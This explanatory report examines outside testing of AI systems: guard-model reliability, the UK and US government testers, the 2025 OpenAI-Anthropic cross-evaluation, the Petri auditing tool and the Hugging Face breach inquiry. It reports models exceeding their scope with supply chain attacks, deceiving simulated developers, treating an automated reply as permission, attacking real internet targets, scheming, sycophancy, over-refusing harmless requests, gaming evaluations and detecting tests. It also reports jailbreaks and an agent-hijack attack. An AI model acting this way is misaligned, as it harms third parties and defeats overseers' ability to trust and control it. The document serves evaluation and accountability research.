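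Guards made for conversation may do badly on agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. *BraveGuard* (2026), whose authors offer a competing guard, reports that Qwen3Guard caught 15.8 per cent of unsafe behaviour in one agent test and NemoGuard caught 30.3 per cent. Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model, caught 98.3 per cent but was right on only 55.2 per cent of all cases because it labelled too many safe cases unsafe.

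*Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guards generally trade more misses for fewer false alarms, which fits the low recall and low false-positive rates in both Hu's results and the table. It also attacked five guards with modified versions of examples that all five had caught. More than 90 per cent of the attacks got past an earlier version of Granite Guardian, and more than 60 per cent got past two other guards. A deployer who tests a guard only with ordinary harmful requests will overestimate how well it protects against people trying to evade it.

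### When two filters miss the same cases

A guard model from a second company is organisationally independent of the developer, since that company has no stake in the developer's launch. Its errors may still be statistically correlated with those of another detector, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of harmful cases. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

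0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055,

or 5.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, one detector alone lets 100 through, two independent detectors let 10 through, and the correlated pair lets 55 through. The second detector is still worth having. But a deployer who simply multiplied the two miss rates would expect less than a fifth of the harmful requests that actually get past.

Language models from different companies share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On a leaderboard covering 71 of them, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came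 from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that removes the agreement accurate models would reach by chance. In its simplest form it is

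(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

On harmful cases, the two independent detectors above would agree 82 per cent of the time, because both would catch 81 per cent and both would miss 1 per cent. The correlated pair agrees 91 per cent of the time, which is 9 points higher out of a possible 18. This gives 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

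Goel and colleagues used it to study AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher, 51 per cent to 41, on a multiple-choice version with known answers. This could happen without any favouritism because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks that answer as correct.

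This also affects how reliable a test of guards is. Five language models labelled the BabelSafe items. If those models and a guard share a blind spot, the test will count some of the guard's misses as correct. Investigators who use AI models to analyse evidence face a similar problem.

Both 2025 studies found that errors grow more alike as models improve, which suggests that better guards may not be more independent. But the studies relied mostly on exam questions, and neither tested guard models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, is closer to a test of guard models. It tested combinations of filters on 560 agent actions that a filter should block. Two AI judges from the same company each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions, and 5.2 per cent were missed by both. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1 per cent. The correlation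 between their errors is about 0.43, close to that in the invented example.

Using a judge from another company helped only a little. Yang converts each pair's joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent filters, so two fully independent filters count as 2. Pairs of judges from one company counted as 1.21 to 1.32, and pairs that included a judge from another company, for which Yang had good records, counted as 1.31 to 1.43. A judge paired with a set of fixed text-matching rules counted as 1.80 to 2.13. A different method seems to add more than a different supplier does, as Anthropic's results with its probe also suggest.

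Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard to recognise rather than because they share a flaw. Yang estimates that this explains 32 to 62 per cent of the overlap, depending on the method. Yang found no correlation between the fixed rules' misses and the judges', but could not establish that they were independent. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of cases in an unfamiliar set. No attacker was adapting to the filters, so the figures describe ordinary failures better than deliberate evasion.

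A guard model from another company can also be closely related to the model it guards. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from separate sources may share training data, design choices or evaluation methods. BabelGuard, from the BabelSafe project, is an example. Its larger version is derived from a Qwen model and learned to explain its verdicts by training on text that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote. A deployer that used it to guard a Qwen chatbot would have a separate supplier but a closely related model. The best check is to run the chatbot and the guard on the same harmful cases and count how many get past both.

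### Licences and model cards

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy the model. An auditor can therefore test it without asking OpenAI, and a deployer can keep a fixed copy so that the filter doesn't change between audits. The licence disclaims warranties, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A separate usage policy also applies, according to a report that OpenAI published alongside the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

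A deployer would want to know a guard's recall and false-positive rate for its own kind of policy and in its users' languages. OpenAI published F1 scores of 82.9 per cent on one public test set and 79 to 80 per cent on another. The same score of 80 per cent could come from a guard that catches all the harm but is wrong in a third of its flags, or from one that catches only two thirds of the harm and never raises a false alarm.

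The scores for applying several policies at once are also hard to interpret. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller 43.6 per cent, but an item counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. A model with an independent 86 per cent chance of being right about each of five policies would score 47 per cent. OpenAI didn't say how many policies there were, so a deployer can't work out how reliable a single verdict is.

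The report tests the models in 14 languages with a general-knowledge exam. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3 per cent in Spanish and 60.2 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI says the exam doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content in those languages, but the gap is a good reason to test the model's classification in Yoruba before relying on it. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning may contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy it was given. A user who appeals against a block should therefore get a human's explanation as well as the model's.

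Guard models can also take in only a limited amount of text. *RePolicy* (2026) ran Granite Guardian 4.1 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and allotted 768 to the user's text and 6,500 to the record of what the agent did. Other guards in the comparison had a limit of 32,768. If a conversation exceeds the limit, the deployer has to cut or split it, and the guard can't score harm in any part it doesn't receive.

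### Who answers for a failure

OpenAI leaves the use of the verdicts to the deployer, whom it calls the developer: "Developers decide how, if at all, to use those conclusions". This is partly fair, because the deployer picks the policy, the threshold and the languages it serves, and it alone sees the traffic. It must also decide what to do with an uncertain verdict. One of Yang's judges often returned a referral for human review instead of a decision. It missed 1.4 per cent of the actions if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they didn't, and the higher figure applies to a deployer with no reviewers.

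The supplier should be accountable for its claims about the guard model and for any weakness it knew of and didn't disclose. It can't be expected to answer for a policy it never saw, and it can't recall a model already downloaded. The developer of the guarded model remains responsible for that model's output, with or without a filter.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a lethal dose to a customer in Yoruba, and the guard model lets the answer through. If the pharmacy's policy didn't mention doses, the pharmacy is responsible for the guard's failure. If the policy did mention them, and the guard stops the same answer in English but not in Yoruba, responsibility depends on whether the guard's supplier claimed to cover Yoruba and whether the pharmacy tested the guard in that language. In either case, the developer of the chatbot's model has to explain why it recommended the dose. Nobody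 can settle these questions unless the pharmacy kept the exchange, the guard's decision, and the versions of the guard and policy running that day.

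## Government testers: the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI

Unlike a downloadable guard model, an unreleased model is available to outside testers only if its developer provides it. Two government bodies have arranged such access with several of the largest developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. By October 2026 the Trump administration, which prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work carries the older name.

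### From the agreement to the report

Both institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers. AISI lists "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. CAISI's first agreements were also with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after renegotiating its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

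The developer then supplies a version of the model, which it may continue to train, so the released model may differ somewhat from the one the institute tested. NIST says developers frequently provide models with "reduced or removed safeguards". CAISI can also work in classified settings with specialists from other agencies, which few private evaluators could do.

The time and computing power available affect a test's result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an AISI test in which OpenAI models had to take control of part of a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

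Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer and may publish some of them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from July 2025, when CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

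### Why testers switch the filters off

CAISI left ChatGPT Agent's protections on to test whether an attacker could get past them. Testing what the model itself can do, or tends to do, requires a version without the filters.

Suppose two models run the same task 1,000 times. With no filter, model A carries out a forbidden attack in 300 runs and model B in 60. Model A's filter stops 99 per cent of the attacks and model B's stops 95 per cent, so with the filters on, each model completes three. A tester who saw only the filtered versions would rate them as equally safe. If both companies later loosened their filters so that they stopped only 80 per cent, model A would complete 60 attacks and model B 12. In general,

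attacks completed = attacks the unfiltered model would complete × share the filter misses.

A tester can measure only the product of the two terms while the filter is on. Testing with the filter off measures the first term, and comparing the two results gives the second, the filter's miss rate. That rate may depend on the model, though, because a more capable model may be better at disguising an attack.

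The unfiltered figure matters because developers change filter thresholds and exempt some customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and because attackers find ways past the filter. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Testing without filters can also be dangerous, as AISI learned in July 2026. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. The agents didn't need to escape, because AISI had given them internet access. According to OpenAI, this was to let them download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. Willison called the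 outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the missing classifiers.

AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It published an incident report, a list of security changes in October, and later an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. That is more than many developers disclose about their own mistakes, but AISI was investigating itself.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

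AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and published its own account on 28 September 2026, after the launch. It looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on, and ran the tests in a simulation with Astra's cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the still older GPT-5.5. Astra's methods included deceiving simulated developers with false identities and slipping harmful code into shared projects.

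The original instructions may have been vague, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

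The 29.2 per cent rate was measured on an unfiltered model in one set of simulations, so customers can't use it to estimate how often the public version would attack anything. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The rate could therefore be too low or too high, since a model might behave better if it suspects a test or worse if it concludes that no real system is at risk. After reading the transcripts, AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

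OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. On its launch page, OpenAI reported a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond their permitted scope. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to Astra's system card. The software-security company Socket discussed both sets of results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It accepted that Astra had behaved better in OpenAI's tests, but said this doesn't establish that the model will stay within its limits everywhere.

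Both sets of figures may well be correct, because they come from different tasks. A developer is likely to fix the failures it already tests for, and OpenAI had based its scope test on lessons from an earlier incident. AISI tested a different situation and found a weakness that a reader would have ruled out after seeing OpenAI's headline figure of zero. This is a strong argument for letting outside testers design their own tests instead of only rerunning the developer's.

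### What a developer has to do with the result

Neither institute can delay a release. AISI depends on agreements that developers may decline to renew, and no UK statute gives it a right to access a model or block its release. The European Commission, by contrast, has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finished the framework in August, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it had still not released the text in September. Outsiders therefore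 couldn't check what the companies had agreed to.

The US government has stronger tools than CAISI, such as the export controls it used to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 for part of the summer of 2026. But other officials control that power, and a CAISI test result doesn't trigger it automatically.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would make test results binding. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such a review. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could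 go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed reviewer could let a model through by default.

For now, developers decide whether to make changes after a test. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes improved its security and strengthened its safeguards. That work included the ChatGPT Agent test and attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. The claim is plausible, though it comes from the company. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's session is embarrassing, and fixing it needn't delay a launch. A finding like the one about Astra is harder to act on, because it may require retraining the model or postponing its release.

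Published results can also be useful to people other than the developer. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, again without its safeguards, had broken into the simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do this. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no human or AI team responded to intrusions and a network fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still used the result to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

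### Public money and political direction

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs the company it is testing to hire it again. But both still need the developer to invite them to test its next model. A developer could respond to an unwelcome report by offering less time or an older snapshot, and the public might never find out. AISI has also done research with Anthropic, one of the companies it tests, and that work may build goodwill on both sides.

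There is little sign that this has made AISI timid. It published the Astra result even though OpenAI was calling the model its best aligned, and it named both companies' models in the report on its own incident. Refusing access would also be awkward for a developer that advertises its cooperation with governments. These are good reasons to trust what AISI publishes, but readers can't tell from them which tests it was not allowed to run.

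CAISI's position is more difficult because its role includes helping the industry. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) points out that when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, he also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in talks on testing methods. Promoting American AI abroad gives the agency a reason to avoid embarrassing it domestically, even if its testers are scrupulous.

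The White House has since taken closer control of CAISI. In April it asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. Some officials thought the reason was the White House's feud with Anthropic. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the new order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI lobbied for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities, perhaps because it respects the centre's technical work, or because it prefers a tester it already knows to the security agencies.

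The Associated Press reported in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is only about an eighth of AISI's.

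A government that controls publication can mislead the public without changing any findings. In July 2026, after the reported order to stop, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI that found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American models. That finding may be accurate, but if a government publishes only the results that favor its own industry, the industry will look safer or stronger than it would if all the results were public.

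### The international guidance for evaluators

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of bodies from nine countries and the European Union. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network wrote its first best-practice guidance to support third-party evaluators and completed it in July 2026.

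*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, consists mostly of advice about measurement. For example, an evaluator should adjust its prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, to avoid tuning the prompts to the questions it reports on. It should also record whether safeguards were on or off, justify that choice, and report any signs that the model recognised a test. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it does not apply to the Astra test or the ChatGPT Agent test.

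The Network sets no rules on who may own or pay an evaluator, which conflicts of interest the evaluator must disclose, or whether the developer may edit or block the evaluator's report. It advises evaluators to consider business objectives, particularly when they work for private firms, but doesn't warn that the client may prefer a particular result.

Another piece of advice is that evaluators should catch technical faults by comparing their early results with the developer's published scores or with other evaluations, and investigating large differences. This is sensible, because a badly configured copy of a model can perform far below its real ability. But it could introduce a bias, because an evaluator that looks for mistakes mainly when it disagrees with the developer will correct more of the errors that hurt the developer than of those that help it. Under this advice, AISI would have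 investigated its 29.2 per cent for Astra because OpenAI reported zero, but a mistaken zero from AISI would have matched OpenAI's result and gone unchecked.

Preregistration would help with this. An evaluator that preregisters a test chooses its experiments and drafts the format of its report before it receives the model, which leaves less room for anyone to change the method once results come in. The Network calls this best practice in its glossary, but none of the steps it sets out for evaluators requires it.

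## Developers testing each other: the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

Competitors can also test each other's models, and they don't depend on public money or answer to a minister. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published their findings in parallel on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

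All six models were already on sale. Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model, and each loosened some of its own external filters so they wouldn't block the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app. They are also out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out and both companies have replaced their models several times since.

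### What each company found

In its largest test, Anthropic used one AI model to generate conversations with another. A version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse harmful requests wrote the user's messages and the details of the setting, starting from 250 short instructions. The standard Claude Opus 4 then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on misuse. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web and plan attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple direct request, though the auditor had also given them background instructions that encouraged cooperation. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. But o3 also refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. Every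 model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing too readily with the user. In the worst cases, which were most common with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, a model at first urged a deluded user to seek help but then began agreeing with the delusion.

The ranking depended partly on the auditor. Bowman and colleagues also used a different auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, and let it choose how to test each model over 50 runs. In those runs, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

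OpenAI ran four groups of tests:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user tried to talk them out of their original instructions.
- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each. The Claude models scored a little lower than o3 and o4-mini. They were most vulnerable to questions about how people did something harmful "in the past".
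- **Invented facts.** Without internet access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did, but it also invented more.
- **Scheming.** With Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios that tempt an AI agent to break a promise, sabotage a task or lie about its work. It ran each one 100 times. Overall, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

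It isn't obvious which company did better on invented facts. On one set of questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so they seem to have differed mainly in how willing they were to guess. OpenAI stressed that refusals make a model less useful, but a company selling a cautious model could have presented the same figures as a success. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance probably lay between the two companies' approaches.

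### Why a rival might be a good tester, or a bad one

A rival developer offers skilled staff with no stake in the launch, as well as its own tests, which may cover different subjects. OpenAI found some of Anthropic's tests useful because they covered subjects outside its own priorities, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. Each company published results in which the other's model beat its own, which is some evidence of candour.

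Each company could still have gained from an embarrassing result for the other. Anthropic partly addressed this by hiding model names from its judge, although a model occasionally identified itself. Hiding names also doesn't remove an AI judge's tendency to favour models similar to itself. OpenAI's best safeguard was checking answers by hand. Its automatic grader had marked many polite redirections as successful jailbreaks, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. After reviewing a large selection, OpenAI attributed most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models to grading errors. This finding favoured Anthropic, which suggests OpenAI wasn't seeking a damaging headline.

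The opposite danger is that the companies were too lenient with each other. They exchanged results before publication, which Anthropic said was to avoid major misunderstandings. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also let each company ask for gentler wording, and readers can't tell whether either did. Both reports are courteous, and both companies used them to mention improvements in their newer models, but none of this shows that anyone softened a finding. An outside body could have reduced the suspicion by approving the list of tests in advance and holding both sets of results until each company had submitted its own. Apollo helped to arrange the exercise, but neither company describes Apollo or anyone else doing this.

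Competition law is another constraint, because the United States and the European Union both restrict agreements between competitors. If OpenAI tested Anthropic's next model, it would learn what the model could do and perhaps when it was coming out. If both companies promised to hold back any model that failed, a regulator might ask whether they were agreeing to limit supply. The 2025 exercise avoided most of these difficulties because the companies tested products that any customer could buy. It did not show how rivals could lawfully test a model early enough to affect its release.

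Even access to a released model can end for commercial reasons. iAfrica reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Both teams still said they wanted to work together again.

### Tests built for someone else's model

A comparison with a rival's model can be unfair even if the tester is honest. Suppose models A and B are each vulnerable to 100 of 1,000 possible attacks, with 20 in common. If A's developer collects the 100 attacks that work on A and tries them on B, only 20 will succeed. B will look much safer than A, although the two are equally vulnerable.

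For its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took conversations that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models and replayed them on the other models. It said it had expected Claude to do well for this reason and warned against treating the scores as a like-for-like comparison. It gave a similar warning about the scheming scenarios, most of which it had developed against its own smaller reasoning models.

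Anthropic's problem was the software it used to run the models. Bowman and colleagues ran their main test through a text-only setup built for Claude, instead of OpenAI's own mechanism for letting a model use tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations. The setup also discarded a reasoning model's working between turns. Such handicaps can make a model look safer than it is, because an agent that can't use its tools properly can't carry out a sabotage plan. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, which used the proper tool mechanism but still discarded the working, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of that difference to its setup.

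Access was also uneven. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and noticed that Opus 4 often avoided the language of deception while planning a misleading answer. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. Both companies disclosed these problems but didn't solve them, and both said they weren't aiming for precise comparisons. One fix would be for each developer to supply the software for running its own model while the rival supplies the tests.

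### Cross-testing since 2025

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on Anthropic's tests, hoped the exercise would become a regular practice. Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing test materials would reach more people.

In September 2026, press accounts of a second round of testing conflicted. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described talks on a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models through the API and keep none of the data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Neither article reported a signed agreement. Because the proposed deal covered only commercially available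 models, it would have repeated the main limitation of the 2025 exercise.

Developers can also test competitors' released models without an agreement. In a study described by Anthropic, participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles. They found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them.

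Companies that don't sell a rival model now make such comparisons too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes how the startup Gray Swan tested how often models cheat to get a high score. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. It has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, which makes its own models, but an Nvidia model was still the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions. An outside firm like this avoids the direct conflict between competitors, though it still needs to disclose its business ties.

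### Petri, an auditor that anyone can run

In October 2025, Anthropic followed its own advice about publishing test materials by releasing an automated auditing tool, which Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes. A researcher writes an instruction in ordinary English. An auditor model invents the setting, plays the user and makes up the replies from any software the tested model tries to use. If the tested model refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. Finally, a judge model picks out quotations from the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid shutdown.

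One instruction, which Anthropic had already used in the 2025 exercise, tells the auditor to pose as a partner in a wealth-management firm. The auditor plants a file saying that the AI adviser will soon have to favour risky investments with high fees. In that exercise, GPT-4.1 read the file and drew up a portfolio that would have roughly tripled the fees of a 68-year-old widow who disliked volatility.

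Anthropic's first trial of Petri used 111 instructions to test 14 models from several developers. Five models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) each served as both auditor and judge. Each tested model had 555 conversations, one for each instruction and auditor. All five judges scored every conversation, which gave each tested model 2,775 scores on every scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results.

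This method spreads the judging across companies, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. When the same judge scored a conversation twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. At 0.8, roughly a fifth of the variation in single scores is noise. Averaging thousands of scores removes most of that noise, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. GPT-5 was more lenient towards OpenAI's models than the other judges. If one judge in five marks a company's models 1 point too low for misconduct, the average is 0.2 points too low. Without a reliable human score for comparison, nobody can be sure that GPT-5 was the judge in error.

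Anthropic originally controlled nearly all the important parts of Petri: the auditor's instructions, the starting scenarios, the scales and the judge's prompt, which it had tuned for Claude Opus 4.1. Petri is open source, so users can change any of these, and Anthropic encourages them to. But if two organisations change the criteria, their "Petri scores" may measure different things.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep the tool independent of any AI company, so that people would see its results as neutral. Meridian's control of future versions addresses part of the conflict of interest, but it doesn't change who runs the test on a new Claude model or who decides which scores to publish. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every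 Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it also has many chances to fix the particular faults that Petri measures.

Outside groups have used Petri more than they have validated it. AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version and later made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research, which is good evidence that experts find the tool useful. But in the checks in its technical post, Anthropic compared AI judges with one another rather than with a panel of people, and its handover announcement cites users but no independent study of the scores. Anthropic advises researchers to read a sample of conversations and calibrate the judge before relying on it.

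Models can also detect that they are being tested. In the first version, the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in real chats, and its messages contained nearly six times as many questions. Later versions screen out implausible moves by the auditor and can test a model inside the software its real users have. These changes should make the tests more realistic, but a low score for misconduct could still mean that the model detected the test.

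### What a rival can't see

A competitor's tests can replace a developer's unsupported claims about how its released model behaves. If Anthropic can get GPT-4.1 to help plan an attack, OpenAI can't reasonably say that the unfiltered model always refuses. A rival with good tools may well do this kind of testing better than a small nonprofit.

Such testing can't replace an audit of the developer. Anthropic couldn't find out whether OpenAI had seen the same behaviour before launch, who had considered it acceptable, or what in the training had caused it. OpenAI likewise couldn't investigate what caused Opus 4's misleading answers. Neither company saw the systems the other ran internally, where an AI agent may have more tools and weaker filters than any customer's version. The exercise also didn't oblige either company to fix anything.

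Giving the rival more access would answer some of these questions, but the records needed to explain a model's faults also help a competitor build a better one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the outside assessors OpenAI signed in November 2026 can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI would have little reason to show any of that to Anthropic. A developer can share these records more safely with an examiner that doesn't sell a competing model.

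## An outside inquiry after an incident: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI opened internal records to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that don't sell AI models. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, when hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in it on 21 July. METR then called for independent researchers to conduct or at least review investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By 29 July, METR had an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the breach.

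### The terms of the inquiry

Three people carried out the investigation and described its terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who took part under a contract with METR. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

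The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had less than the employee-level access that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for. They also couldn't run the main model involved, an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and removed its own researchers' access too.

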